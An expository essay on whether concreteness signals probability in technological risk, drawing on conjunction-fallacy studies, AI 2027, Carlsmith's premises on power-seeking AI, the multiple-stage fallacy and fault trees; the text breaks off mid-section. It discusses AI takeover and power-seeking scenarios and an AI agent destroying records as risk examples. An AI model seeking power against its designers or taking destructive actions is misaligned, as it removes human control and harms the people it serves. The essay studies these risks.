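# Is concreteness a reliable guide to the probability of a technological risk?

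## What concreteness means and why it gets taken for likelihood

In discussions of technological risk, concreteness loosely means how specific and easy to picture a warning is. "The chlorine tank behind the school may leak this winter" is more concrete than "industrial chemistry may one day do great harm." Listeners often trust concrete warnings more, and many treat the concreteness itself as a sign that the event is likely, a habit related to others that psychologists have studied since the early 1970s. The habit matters in arguments about artificial intelligence because some of the gravest warnings about it are also among the hardest to picture.

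Suppose a safety team at an AI company has two claims in front of it and time to work seriously on only one:

- (E) Within two years, an AI agent with routine access leaks or destroys a large organisation's data.
- (C) By 2050, AI systems permanently take control from humanity, by whatever route.

An AI agent is a program that works through a task in many steps with little supervision, using tools such as a file system or an email account. E describes an everyday harm, meaning damage of a familiar kind and limited scale. C describes a catastrophic risk, a possible event that would kill a large share of humanity or permanently take control from it. Most people would readily call E both more concrete and more likely than C, and they may well be right on both counts. But it is unclear whether E's being more concrete is any evidence that it is more likely.

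### Three meanings, and nearness

"Concrete" can refer to at least three properties of a claim. Specificity is how many conditions must hold for the claim to be true. Vividness is how easily a description evokes images and feelings, regardless of what it asserts. Grounding is how much the claim is based on observed cases, a tested mechanism or measurements.

A claim can be specific, grounded in evidence or vivid without being all three, as one sentence about each of E and C shows. E can be written as "Before the end of 2028, an AI agent with write access causes an organisation of more than 10,000 employees to file a legally required notice of data loss." This is highly specific and fairly well grounded, since organisations already lose data through faulty software and careless staff, but it evokes no mental picture. C can be written as "By 2050 the machines hold the keys to the world and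 will never hand them back." This evokes a picture immediately, but it adds no conditions to C and no evidence for it.

Wording alone can change how concrete a statement seems. *The Effect of Concrete Wording on Truth Judgements* (Henderson, Vallée-Tourangeau and Simons, 2019) used pairs of trivia statements that made the same claim in different words, such as "The Roe River flows into the Missouri River" and a version that called the Roe a tributary of the Missouri. Briefly trained student raters scored the statements from 1 (most concrete) to 4 (most abstract). The versions with an action verb averaged 1.67, and the other versions averaged 3.27.

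The best measurement of how closely specificity and picturability are related comes from a study of single words. In *On abstraction*, Bolognesi, Burgers and Caselli (2020) compared two scores for 13,518 English nouns. One was an existing rating of how concrete people find the word, which mostly reflects whether they can see or touch the thing. The other was based on the word's place in WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a tree from the general (furniture) to the specific (rocking chair). The correlation was between about 0.26 and 0.36, depending on how specificity was calculated, so each score leaves most of the variation in the other unexplained. The study covered nouns rather than forecasts, so the result does not carry over directly to claims like E and C, but it does make it hard to assume that specific things are picturable. In *Beyond concreteness*, Bolognesi (2025) gives the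 example of religion, which narrows to Christianity, then Protestantism, then Calvinism, a very specific concept that still can't be seen.

Researchers have also treated these properties as one. An influential definition, which Bolognesi and colleagues quote to criticise, describes concrete thoughts as "more specific, detailed, vivid, and imageable", as though these came as a set. The list omits grounding, which is arguably the property that bears most directly on probability. A grounded claim need not be easy to picture. In *Analyzing the historical rate of catastrophes*, Jacob Steinhardt counted 11 events since 1500, or roughly 2% a year, that each killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade. He warns that many of the historical numbers involve guesswork, but the count is still evidence of how often such events happen, which vivid description alone can't provide.

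People also treat nearness as part of concreteness. Psychologists call the opposite of nearness psychological distance, meaning how far something seems from oneself in time, space, social closeness or likelihood. E is at most two years away and could strike one's own employer, while C may be 25 years away and has happened to nobody. Construal-level theory, from social psychology, holds that people think about distant things more abstractly, so C may feel abstract partly because of its date. Distance also includes likelihood, so if C feels remote because the listener already thinks it improbable, the feeling only reflects that opinion, and the listener should not count it as a second reason.

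### The arithmetic

Three rules of probability do most of the work in comparing such claims. The numbers below are invented.

- P(A and B) ≤ P(A). If E has a 40% chance, and an incident of that kind has a 10% chance of striking a hospital, then E at a hospital has a 4% chance.
- P(A or B) ≥ P(A). If C has a 2% chance by one route and a 1% chance by another, and the two cannot both happen, the chance by either route is 3%.
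- Posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio. If the odds on E are 1 to 4 (20%), and a test result is three times as probable if E is true as if E is false, the odds become 3 to 4 (about 43%).

The third rule is Bayes' rule in odds form. Its likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The first two rules follow from treating an event as a set of possibilities, as *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) does. Adding a condition removes possibilities from the set, and allowing an alternative adds some. The first rule holds whether or not A and B are independent, so it still applies when the added detail fits the story well.

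These rules can't rank E against C, because they compare a claim only with its own narrower and wider versions, and neither E nor C contains the other. Both claims also mix broad and narrow terms. C leaves the route open, which widens it enormously, but "permanently" narrows it severely, as does "humanity" if it means everyone. The "or" in E (leaks or destroys) widens it, while its deadline, kind of access and size of victim narrow it. A team can't call E likelier because it is more specific, since adding conditions never makes a claim likelier, nor can it call C likelier because it is more general, since that inference works only when one claim contains the other.

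### What a reliable proxy would have to do

Concreteness is a reliable guide to probability if, among claims roughly alike in subject, deadline and scale of harm, the more concrete ones come true more often. Suppose independent readers rated half of 200 two-year forecasts about AI incidents as concrete before anyone knew the outcomes. If 30 of the concrete forecasts came true and 15 of the others did, that would be some reason to trust concreteness as a guide for forecasts of that type. But another property might explain the difference. People can easily picture a data leak partly because data leaks happen, so vivid claims might come true more often because they are grounded in actual events.

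Such a test needs outcomes, but much of the research on judgment doesn't use them. Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *How generalizable is good judgment?*, separate two standards. Judgments are coherent if they respect the axioms of probability or logic, and correspondent, or accurate, if they agree with what happens. A team member who gives C a 2% chance and "C by way of a cyberattack" a 3% chance is incoherent, and we can tell this without waiting until 2050. A colleague who says 2% and 1% is coherent, but those estimates may still be twenty times too high or too low.

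In *Introduction to the special issue*, Dunwoody (2009) reports the psychologist Kenneth Hammond's argument that people often look irrational when researchers test their consistency, but fairly capable when researchers test their accuracy about real events. The most famous evidence against detailed stories is the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge "A and B" more probable than A alone. This is a failure of consistency, so it proves that people make a mistake but doesn't show how often their forecasts are wrong.

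Zhu, Newall and colleagues did find, though, that more coherent people also tended to be more accurate. They propose that people estimate probabilities by drawing samples in the mind, and that drawing more samples improves both coherence and accuracy. *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, by Collins, Mandel and colleagues, builds on earlier findings that giving more coherent judges more weight can improve a pooled forecast. Incoherence is therefore a fair warning sign about a forecaster, but checking for it is a poor substitute for a record of how accurate their past forecasts were.

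*Making Detailed Predictions Makes (Some) Predictions Worse* describes 19 experiments in which 10,895 people made 415,960 predictions about 724 professional games. Those who also had to predict details, such as how many hits each baseball team would get, were worse at predicting who would win. Slides from a talk on the research by Kelly (2014) suggest why. Predicting the score did not change people's beliefs about what usually happens, but it made them more likely to think that this game would be the exception. Over 126 games, 73.6% of those who predicted only the winner picked in line with their own beliefs about the usual result, compared with 69.9% of those who also predicted the score. In *When Deciding How to Bet, Less Detailed Information May Be Better*, the Association for Psychological Science describes similar results from Suk and colleagues for real bets. People who bet on a win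 or a loss predicted the result more accurately than people who bet on the score.

These effects are evidence against the idea that working out the details of a scenario necessarily improves a forecaster's judgment of the general outcome. But they are small and come from a domain with clear rules and plentiful data. They also concern how working out details affects the forecaster, not whether detailed warnings about technology come true less often than vague ones.

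### Two suspicions that point in opposite directions

Some people distrust detailed warnings because detail is persuasive. Steinhardt thinks stories convey concrete risks well but are a bad way to predict the future, since most are "far too specific to be probable" and follow short, simple causal chains, while real events have many causes at once. He notes that most competitive forecasters start from historical cases. Tversky and Kahneman give the example of an attorney who fills in guesses about an unknown motive, which makes the case more coherent but, by the first rule above, less probable. On this view, the safety team should be wary of anyone who offers a gripping ten-step account of how AI takes over.

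Others worry that people never consider the general warning fairly. In her talk *Will AI end everything?* (2023), Katja Grace, who has worked on AI risk for many years, said that "abstraction is a thing about your mind, not the world". She compared calling AI risk abstract to calling the Second World War abstract because it is 1935 and the war has not happened yet. If C happens, it will happen on particular days and through particular machines, however vaguely people picture them now. According to Reed's *A Taxonomic Analysis of Abstraction*, an idea may be abstract because it has no material referent, because it keeps only some attributes of a thing, or because it applies to many particular instances. C is abstract in the second and third senses, but the event it describes would be as material as any other.

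Grace's remark shows why "I cannot picture it" does not imply "it is not real", but it gives no reason to think C likely, because every disaster that never happens would also have been concrete if it had. Britain issued gas masks to its civilians in 1938 for gas raids that did not come. People were right to fear a general European war but wrong about the gas raids, even though the raids were vivid and had a precedent in the gas attacks of 1914–18. Later in the same talk, Grace also says that the basic argument for catastrophe does not really work at a high level of abstraction, and she breaks it into quantities that a listener can dispute one at a time, such as the share of AI systems that will have goals of their own.

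Some people who take AI risk seriously find it an obstacle that they can't picture it. *Seeking tangible examples of AI catastrophes*, a request on the Effective Altruism Forum, came from someone who was sympathetic to the cause but struggled to imagine what a catastrophe would look like, and who thought that many colleagues and relatives had the same difficulty. It asked for stories of about 500 words, each saying what the AI was for, how its behaviour went wrong, how it physically killed people and why careful designers might have missed the danger. The AI Alignment Forum has a steady supply of such stories and keeps a whole category for them, which Dakara and Pfau, in *AI Risk Concrete Stories*, describe as a way to make abstract risks more tangible. A different request, *Strongest real-world examples supporting AI risk claims?*, asked for observed behaviour of existing systems that might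 scale up to the feared kind. Both requests were for something more concrete. Stories could make the risk more vivid, but only the observed behaviour could give a sceptic new evidence about the world.

One reply to *Seeking tangible examples of AI catastrophes* rejected the search for such examples, arguing that most of the probability of existential risk probably lies in events that make no clear story. The commenter quoted the philosopher Nick Bostrom on "good-story bias", the idea that if films and novels shape our sense of what is realistic, we will overrate futures that make good plots and dismiss dull ones as far-fetched. Bostrom offers this as a supposition, and the commenter gives no evidence for where the probability lies. Still, some serious accounts of catastrophe would make poor stories. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) describes one with no single dramatic event,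 in which disinformation, concentrated wealth and power, and other harms interact until together they cause or amount to a catastrophe. C would cover this scenario if it resulted in a permanent loss of human control.

People can also have a better reason to demand detail than a failure of imagination, which is to find out whether there is anything to test. *Varieties of doom* argues that people use "doom" for several different outcomes at once, so someone who stops believing in one moves the anxiety to another. The phrase "by whatever route" opens C to the same complaint, because a critic who refutes five routes has not refuted C.

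Both suspicions can be right. Tversky and Kahneman make both points in a single passage on scenarios. A chain of causally linked events can seem more probable than some of those events alone, while people underestimate an outcome that "can occur in many unlikely ways", such as the failure of a careful plan. The team member who gave 3% to a cyberattack takeover and 2% to takeover by any route may have made both mistakes, overestimating the scenario that was described and underestimating the other routes. We can't tell from the two numbers alone which one should change.

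## Stating the claim and counting what must happen

A warning about a technology usually reaches people as a story, and nobody can estimate the probability of a story without first deciding which parts have to come true. Suppose a colleague tells the safety team a story about a tired contractor at a hospital who gives a coding agent an administrator's password. The agent misreads an instruction to clear out old files and deletes 40,000 patient records, and nobody notices until the backups have copied the deletions.

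The team can turn this into a version of E by fixing an event, a deadline and a way to settle disputes: "By 31 December 2028, an AI agent with routine access destroys records at an organisation of more than 10,000 employees, and the organisation reports the loss to a regulator." It can then take each detail of the story and ask whether the claim would still hold if that detail were false. The tiredness, the contractor, the hospital and the 40,000 all drop out. Four conditions remain, here with invented probabilities:

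- Organisations of that size give agents the power to change important records (95%).
- Given that, at least one agent issues a destructive command (90%).
- Given both, the safeguards fail in at least one such case (60%).
- Given all three, a victim reports the loss (80%).

The product is about 41%. Adding back the hospital condition, at one chance in ten, cuts it to about 4%, and adding back the contractor, at one in five, cuts it to less than 1%. The first condition removes a twentieth of the probability, while the hospital removes nine tenths. A claim with ten nearly certain conditions can be more likely than a claim with one far-fetched condition, so counting conditions isn't enough to tell which claim is more likely.

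Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on rationality and AI risk, recommends this sort of stripping down in *Burdensome Details*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences. He asks of every part of a prediction, "How do we know this detail?" If someone describes a slide into nanotechnological war that starts when China rejects an arms-control agreement, he asks why it would be China. Evidence that such a war could happen is not evidence that China would be the country to reject the agreement. The AI Alignment Forum's entry on *Burdensome details* adds that a forecaster can sum over anything left unstated. A forecast that doesn't name the country is more probable because it covers a rejection by any country.

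Yudkowsky also suggests adding up improbability in bits, where each bit halves the probability. A claim with a 1 in 2 chance has one bit of improbability, and a claim with a 1 in 16 chance has four. If the two claims are independent, together they have five bits, or a 1 in 32 chance of both being true. He thinks people tend to average the improbabilities instead, so adding a plausible detail can make an implausible claim seem more likely.

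### Linda and the forecasters

The best-known evidence for that tendency comes from a question about a fictional woman called Linda. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, studied philosophy, worried about discrimination and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. Tversky and Kahneman asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second option can't be more probable, but 85% chose it. The two psychologists then tried several changes to make the mistake harder to commit.

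| Version of the Linda question | Share who favoured "bank teller and feminist" |
|---|---|
| Choose the more probable statement | 85% |
| Rate each statement from 1 to 9 | 82% |
| Rate "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | 57% |
| Choose which statement to bet on for $10 | 56% |
| Rate each statement, graduate students with several statistics courses | 36% |

A direct explanation did not help much either. When another 58 students compared two arguments, 65% preferred the one based on Linda's resemblance to a feminist over the one based on the fact that every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

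Tversky and Kahneman concluded that people were judging representativeness, meaning how well a description fits a type, and reporting it as probability. Linda fits "feminist bank teller" better than "bank teller", and most people in a separate group, who were asked only about resemblance, ranked the statements in that order. When the researchers removed the sketch and described Linda only as a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone followed the rule.

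Their test on professional forecasters is closer to the problem of judging warnings. In July 1982, 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts, estimated the chances of events in 1983. One group judged a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union, and the other judged a Russian invasion of Poland together with such a break. The geometric mean, an average that limits the effect of a few very large answers, was 0.14% for the break alone and 0.47% for both events. The participants thus gave the narrower event more than three times the probability of the wider one. Students made a smaller error of the same kind about a flood that would drown more than 1,000 people. They gave a 2.2% chance of such a flood anywhere in North America, but a 3.1% chance of one caused by an earthquake in California.

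Tversky and Kahneman explain the invasion result by saying that when a story includes a cause, people tend to judge how likely the effect would be given that cause. A break in relations is fairly likely if Russia has just invaded Poland, and this raises people's estimate that both will happen, although the invasion itself is improbable. The explanation for Linda doesn't fully apply here, because nobody has a stereotype of 1983 for the invasion to match. A motive has the same effect as a cause in a story about a crime. When students ranked what the police might conclude about a convicted smuggler, 23% thought it more likely that he had killed an employee than that he was a drug addict. The share was 50% when the description of the killing included "to prevent him from talking to the police". In Tversky and Kahneman's experience, an added motive raises the estimate when it explains the act,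 seems fairly likely in itself and would not have occurred to the listener.

This is why they distrust scenarios as the main tool for estimating probability. They accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible and set bounds on an estimate, but they think a chain of causes also gives people an "illusory insight". They allow that people have a sensible reason to like detail, since a forecast that inflation will be between 6% and 9% is more useful than one of 3% to 12%, though the wider forecast is more likely to be right. A listener who values the narrower forecast for its information can easily assume that it is also probable.

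### Did people misread the question?

Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to produce the error, and they warn that the results don't show how common it is. Critics doubt that it is an error at all. Someone who sees "bank teller" next to "feminist bank teller" may reasonably take the first to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. That reading can't explain the Istanbul result, since each analyst saw only one version. It also doesn't explain how a group of physicians ranked the symptoms a patient with a blood clot in the lung might have. In direct comparisons of this type, an average of 91% ranked an unlikely symptom combined with a typical one as more likely than the unlikely symptom alone. The physicians were reminded in the instructions that a patient could have several symptoms, and 60 of the 62 who were asked confirmed that they had read the question that way.

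Tversky and Kahneman also ran a bet that avoided the word "probable", which people may have taken to mean "plausible". Students chose a sequence of colors and would win $25 if it appeared anywhere in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. Of those playing for real money, 65% picked GRGRRR over RGRRR, apparently because its share of greens is closer to the die's. But GRGRRR contains RGRRR, so RGRRR wins whenever GRGRRR does. Real money didn't reduce the error, since 62% of the students who only imagined the bet made the same choice.

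The most effective remedy for the fallacy in the 1983 experiments was to ask about numbers of people instead of percentages. Students estimated what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. 65% of them gave the second group the higher figure. Only 25% did so when the questions asked "how many of the 100 participants", and only 11% when students also estimated how many of the men were over 55. Some critics took results like these to mean that the fallacy largely disappears once people think in frequencies.

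Ralph Hertwig, one of those critics, also argued that people read "bank tellers and feminists" as everyone in either group, much as "friends and colleagues" can include friends who aren't colleagues. In 2001 he and Kahneman ran three experiments, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. Participants estimated how many of 100 people like Linda were bank tellers, "bank tellers and feminists" or "bank tellers and are feminists". The last wording was meant to prevent the "either group" reading. The results partly supported each man. In the second experiment the average estimates were 21 for bank tellers, 30 for "bank tellers and feminists" and 22 for "bank tellers and are feminists", much as Hertwig had predicted. In the other two experiments, estimates for both combined descriptions were higher than for bank tellers alone.

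The replication by Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, had 1,032 participants and contradicted Hertwig on the wording. The average estimate for Linda was about 10 for bank tellers, 19 for the conjunction with "and" and 20 with "and are", a difference of about half a standard deviation (d = 0.5) with either phrase. But the team also tested James, a rebellious dropout from a bohemian family, and found no conjunction effect. The average estimate was 18 for Republicans and about 15 for Republicans who were also artists. The team suggested that James fit "artist" (36 in 100) less well than Linda fit "feminist" (58 in 100), while "Republican" fit him better than "bank teller" fit her. This explanation is plausible and agrees with earlier work, but the team reached it after seeing the data.

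So asking for frequencies greatly reduces the error in one design but does not remove it in another. This is probably because the students in the health survey saw both questions and could notice that one group was part of the other, while each person in the replication saw only one question. Someone who reads a single detailed AI scenario also has no simpler version to compare it with.

The error rate is also less stable than the famous 85% suggests. Marshall and Meins (2026), in *Probability errors in adults' and children's decision-making*, gave the Linda problem to three samples of psychology undergraduates at the same university, who rated each statement from 0 to 100. The error rates were 37%, 45% and 67%, and the researchers found no obvious reason for the spread. In the second sample, only 19% made the error before reading the sketch of Linda. Jason Collins (2019), in *Debating the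 conjunction fallacy*, quotes Yudkowsky's verdict that the fallacy "now ranks among the best replicated" biases. That verdict seems right about the effect's existence, but much too strong if it implies that the effect has a known size or appears in every story.

Another of Marshall and Meins's tasks illustrates how adding a likely step to an unlikely one can make the pair seem more probable than the unlikely step alone. A single player had a 25% chance of drawing a winning poker chip. In a team of two, both members had to draw winning chips, and their chances were 75% and 25%, so the team had a 19% chance. Between 55% and 72% of adults thought the team had the better chance. Asking people to think aloud slightly reduced errors about people like Linda (d = 0.25), but not errors about chips. Even that small gain is hard to interpret, because everyone did the silent version first and the spoken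 version used different characters.

### The detail may be a useful reminder

The objection that best survives these tests is that the analysts who read about Poland may have thought of a real danger that the others had overlooked. A detail can justify a higher estimate by telling people something they hadn't worked out themselves. Someone asked at a glance whether 8,633 has a divisor other than 1 and itself might say 70%. If told that 89 is a divisor, the same person could do the division and say 100%. The narrower claim gets the higher estimate because the first estimate was too low.

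Tversky and Kahneman found some evidence for this. When forecasters judged the probability of a 30% fall in American oil consumption, adding a dramatic rise in prices to the scenario raised the average estimate from 0.22% to 0.36%, a smaller increase than in the Poland question. Tversky and Kahneman guessed that a fall in consumption already makes people think of prices, so mentioning them made less difference. But Poland had been under martial law since December 1981, and professional analysts almost certainly remembered that, though they may not have been thinking of it when they answered.

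The reminder doesn't excuse people who see both statements together, as with Linda or the physicians, because they have the detail in front of them for both answers. For the forecasters, it leaves open which estimate to correct. Yudkowsky suggests that they should have cut the estimate for any prediction joined by "and" by a factor of at least four. He also suggests that they should have read the bare event as a break in relations "for any reason", which would have raised the other estimate. The second suggestion is safer, because the factor of four comes from this one experiment and would cut the estimate far too much when the added detail is almost certain anyway. A commenter on Yudkowsky's earlier essay *Conjunction Fallacy* pointed out that a forecaster who knows about the bias still doesn't know which of the two estimates is off, or by how much.

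### AI 2027

The most widely discussed detailed scenario about AI is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025. Kokotajlo had left OpenAI the year before and founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The scenario describes step by step how AI could develop from the systems of 2025 to superintelligence within a few years. It has two endings, and in one of them the AI takes over.

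The group gives two main reasons for writing in such detail. Working out the whole picture made them notice questions and connections they had missed, and sometimes changed their minds about how likely something was. Concrete predictions also let other people check years later who was right. Both reasons hold even if the full story is improbable. The group compares the exercise to the American military's war games about Taiwan, which are useful even if no war follows the script.

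Critics worry about the story's effect on readers. The review of the scenario in Inference Magazine recommends reading it both as a forecast and as speculative fiction meant to win the reader over to its authors' outlook. Kokotajlo told the writer Jasmine Sun that he was trying to predict what would happen, not to entertain or prove a point. But he also said that the group had the blogger Scott Alexander rewrite the text several times to make it more engaging. A reader who finds the story more convincing because the rewriting made it more vivid has received no new evidence.

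Kokotajlo and Alexander claim much less for the scenario than a casual reader might suppose. On Lawfare's podcast, Kokotajlo called it one of many possible futures, the one that seemed most likely to the team, and said reality would probably differ from it in many ways. These statements are consistent, because the most likely of ten thousand detailed stories can still have well under a 1% chance. Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers might think of it as an 80th-percentile fast case, which means roughly one chance in five that things move at least that quickly. Kokotajlo's median date had already moved back to 2028 by publication. Even the one in five applies only to the speed, and the plot also depends on many other things going a particular way.

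So far, events have moved more slowly than in the scenario, but have not been wildly different from it. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project found that progress on its quantitative measures was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. If that pace held, a development placed 24 months after publication would take about 37 months, arriving in spring 2028 instead of spring 2027. FutureSearch's forecasters had studied the group's models before publication and expected later dates. FutureSearch reports that Kokotajlo and Lifland moved towards its view during 2025, then back in early 2026. It also says the scenario had felt far-fetched to its forecasters, but a year later many specific predictions looked uncomfortably close.

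The scenario's most dramatic events are set in 2027 and later, so nobody can score them as of December 2026. If they don't happen on time, that will count against the dates, which are conditions like any others, but much less against a claim such as C, which allows any route and any date up to 2050. Similarly, a reader can't refute C by finding a silly detail in *AI 2027* or establish it by finding the story believable.

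### Carlsmith's six premises

A claim can also be made specific without characters or a plot, by listing only what has to be true. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, does this for the claim that, by 2070, AI systems seeking power against their designers' intentions will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. These systems outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion, and they make plans and understand how gaining power would affect those plans. Carlsmith gives each premise a probability that assumes the earlier premises are true.

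| Premise | Chance, given the earlier ones | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
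| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The layout lets critics see exactly where they disagree. Someone who accepts every premise except the third, and would put that one at 10%, gets a total of about 1.3%. The layout also shows that the two premises at 40% account for most of the drop, while the last one hardly matters.

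Carlsmith warns readers not to rely heavily on the numbers. Low and high guesses for the premises moved the total between about 1% and 40%, and his own central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He also worried that the whole picture felt like "a very specific way things could go", and that such pictures are usually wrong. In May 2022 he revised the total to above 10%. Because the total is a product, modest increases in two premises can double it. Raising the third from 40% to 60% and the fifth from 40% to 55%, for example, would bring it to 10.6%.

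His total isn't an estimate of C, because C's deadline is twenty years earlier, which should lower the probability, and C also covers losses of control that his premises leave out, which should raise it.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky thinks people shouldn't estimate probabilities like this at all. In a Facebook post later shared on the Effective Altruism Forum, he describes the "multiple-stage fallacy", in which someone divides an event into stages, gives each one a probability and multiplies them to get a misleadingly small number. His main example is a forecast from August 2015, when the election forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each stage a 50% chance, which comes to about 2% overall. Once Trump had passed the first four, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two.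 Prediction markets put it at 74%, and Trump won the nomination.

One surprising result doesn't prove that 2% was a bad estimate in 2015. The Alignment Forum's article *Multiple stage fallacy* concedes that a low starting figure may have been fair, and says the error was in the last stages. A candidate who has won four stages is probably stronger than Silver had believed, so the estimate of that candidate's chance in the fifth should be above 50%.

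This is the reason each stage has to be conditional on the earlier ones. The correct formula for three stages is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

Suppose that controlling advanced AI is either hard or easy, with equal chances, and that a catastrophe needs three successive failures. If control is hard, each failure has a 90% chance, and if it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Before anything happens, each failure taken alone has a 50% chance. The first failure would be strong evidence that control is hard, so it would raise the chance of the second to 82%, and the two together would raise the chance of the third to 89%. The chance of all three is therefore 50% × 82% × 89%, or about 36%, nearly three times the 12.5% that comes from multiplying the three separate 50% chances.

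Carlsmith knew about this problem and tried to correct for it. He says that his probability for the fourth premise went up a lot once he assumed the second and third. Yudkowsky would reply that people rarely adjust enough, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than living through one. That's plausible, though he offers little evidence for it beyond the Silver case. Conditioning can also lower a probability, because an early stage can make a later one less likely if people see it happen and respond. One of Carlsmith's main reasons for doubting the fourth premise is that he expects smaller failures to serve as warnings, leading companies and governments to react.

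A second charge is that people avoid extreme probabilities, so a longer list automatically gives a smaller product. Six stages at 80% each give 26%, while six at 95% each give 74%. Few people could say with confidence whether a particular stage deserves 80% or 95%, yet the choice nearly triples the result. A sceptic who wants a low number can get one by splitting the event into more stages, without lying about any single stage. Carlsmith raises the same worry and tries a version with only three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again comes to about 5%. This is weak reassurance, since he chose those figures to agree with the first set and was used to thinking in six steps. A better test would be to give the long and short versions to different people and compare their totals.

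Yudkowsky's other main target was Jeff Kaufman, who had used a long list of stages to estimate the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. Kaufman replied that his probabilities had been conditional all along, and that he had wanted the answer to be higher. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, he defends the method as a way to make people think through the steps of something large and uncertain. A participant in the online discussion recalled that the best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, used it all the time. This is only a recollection, but the tournament did score people's forecasts.

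Kaufman's argument is stronger. The formula is correct, so a product that is too low must result from bad inputs or missing routes, and someone who skips the multiplication can make both mistakes without noticing. Carlsmith points out that condensing an argument into one or two premises can hide how much it requires. It is sensible to estimate the probability both from the stages and directly for the whole event, and to recheck both estimates if they differ widely.

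Yudkowsky's remaining objection is that people call stages necessary when the event could happen without them. Carlsmith agrees that, for this reason, the product of his probabilities understates even the risk he set out to estimate. Someone might build dangerous systems out of curiosity, without strong incentives, or systems that fall short of his definition might still seize power. He would add "a percentage point or two" for such cases, an adjustment he calls "especially unprincipled".

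## Adding the routes nobody has named

Anyone who estimates C needs an allowance like Carlsmith's extra "percentage point or two", because nobody can list every route to a takeover. People who commit the conjunction fallacy assign too much probability to a detailed story, but they tend to assign too little to whatever a list leaves out.

### The car that won't start

In the classic study, *Fault Trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein used a fault tree, a diagram that engineers draw to trace a failure back to its possible causes, to show why a car might fail to start. It had six named branches, including the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for "all other problems". Students imagined 100 trips delayed by a car that wouldn't start and estimated how many of the delays each branch had caused. Some students saw the whole tree, while others saw a tree with three of the named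 branches missing and a warning that the categories probably didn't cover every possibility.

A student who notices that branches are missing should add their share to "all other problems". *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports how far people fell short of this. The last column of the table gives the share that students or mechanics assigned to the same causes when they saw the whole tree.

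| Who saw the short tree | Branches missing | Given to "all other problems" | Should have been |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 14% | 47% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, other engine problems | 23% | 61% |
| Mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 22% | 44% |

The first group of students moved only about a sixth of the missing share into "all other problems". They spread the rest over the branches they could see, so the battery's share rose from 26% to 43%. The mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience, moved about two fifths. Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive as lay people, which seems a little harsh, but the groups were small (13 mechanics saw the whole tree and 16 the short one). In a second study, people who saw a short tree also thought the car was less likely to fail. This result is the most relevant to C because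 it suggests that a short list of routes can lower the estimate for the whole event.

Nobody compared the answers with garage records, so the experiment shows that the groups disagreed, but not that the people who saw the whole tree were right. They may have overestimated some causes simply because the diagram named them. For example, students attributed 5% of the failures to mischief, while mechanics attributed 2.5% to it.

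Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault Trees?*, tested three explanations for the shortfall. People may not think of the missing causes, they may assign them to a neighbouring branch, or they may trust whoever drew the diagram to have included everything important. That trust is sensible if the diagram comes from someone who has repaired thousands of cars. There is much less reason to trust a list of routes to C, because nobody has seen an AI takeover.

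Doctors make the same mistake with diagnoses they know well. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) described a young woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen to 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. Half of them gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half's list also named appendicitis and two other conditions. The first group gave "none of the above" a probability of 50%, while the second group gave the same possibilities a total of 69%. Appendicitis is a well-known cause of such pain, so even experts can underrate a familiar possibility when nobody mentions it.

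### Support theory

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a general explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). They suggested that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of one event can get different probabilities. Each description has a level of support, written s, which is roughly how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is

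P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

Suppose the support for "AI takes control by some route" is 1 and the support for "AI never takes control" is 49. The judged probability of a takeover is then 1/50, or 2%. Now suppose the question is about a takeover "by cyberattack, by engineered disease, by a gradual handover of decisions or by any other route", and the support for a takeover rises to 3. The judged probability becomes 3/52, or about 6%, although nobody has learned anything new about AI. If the question also lists ways humanity might keep control, the support for that side might double to 98, which would bring the probability back down to about 3%. These numbers are invented, but *Support Theory* reports that unpacking an event in this way raises its judged probability and that unpacking the alternative lowers it.

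For an event A that consists of two separate possibilities, B and C, the theory in its later form says that

s(A) ≤ s(B or C) ≤ s(B) + s(C).

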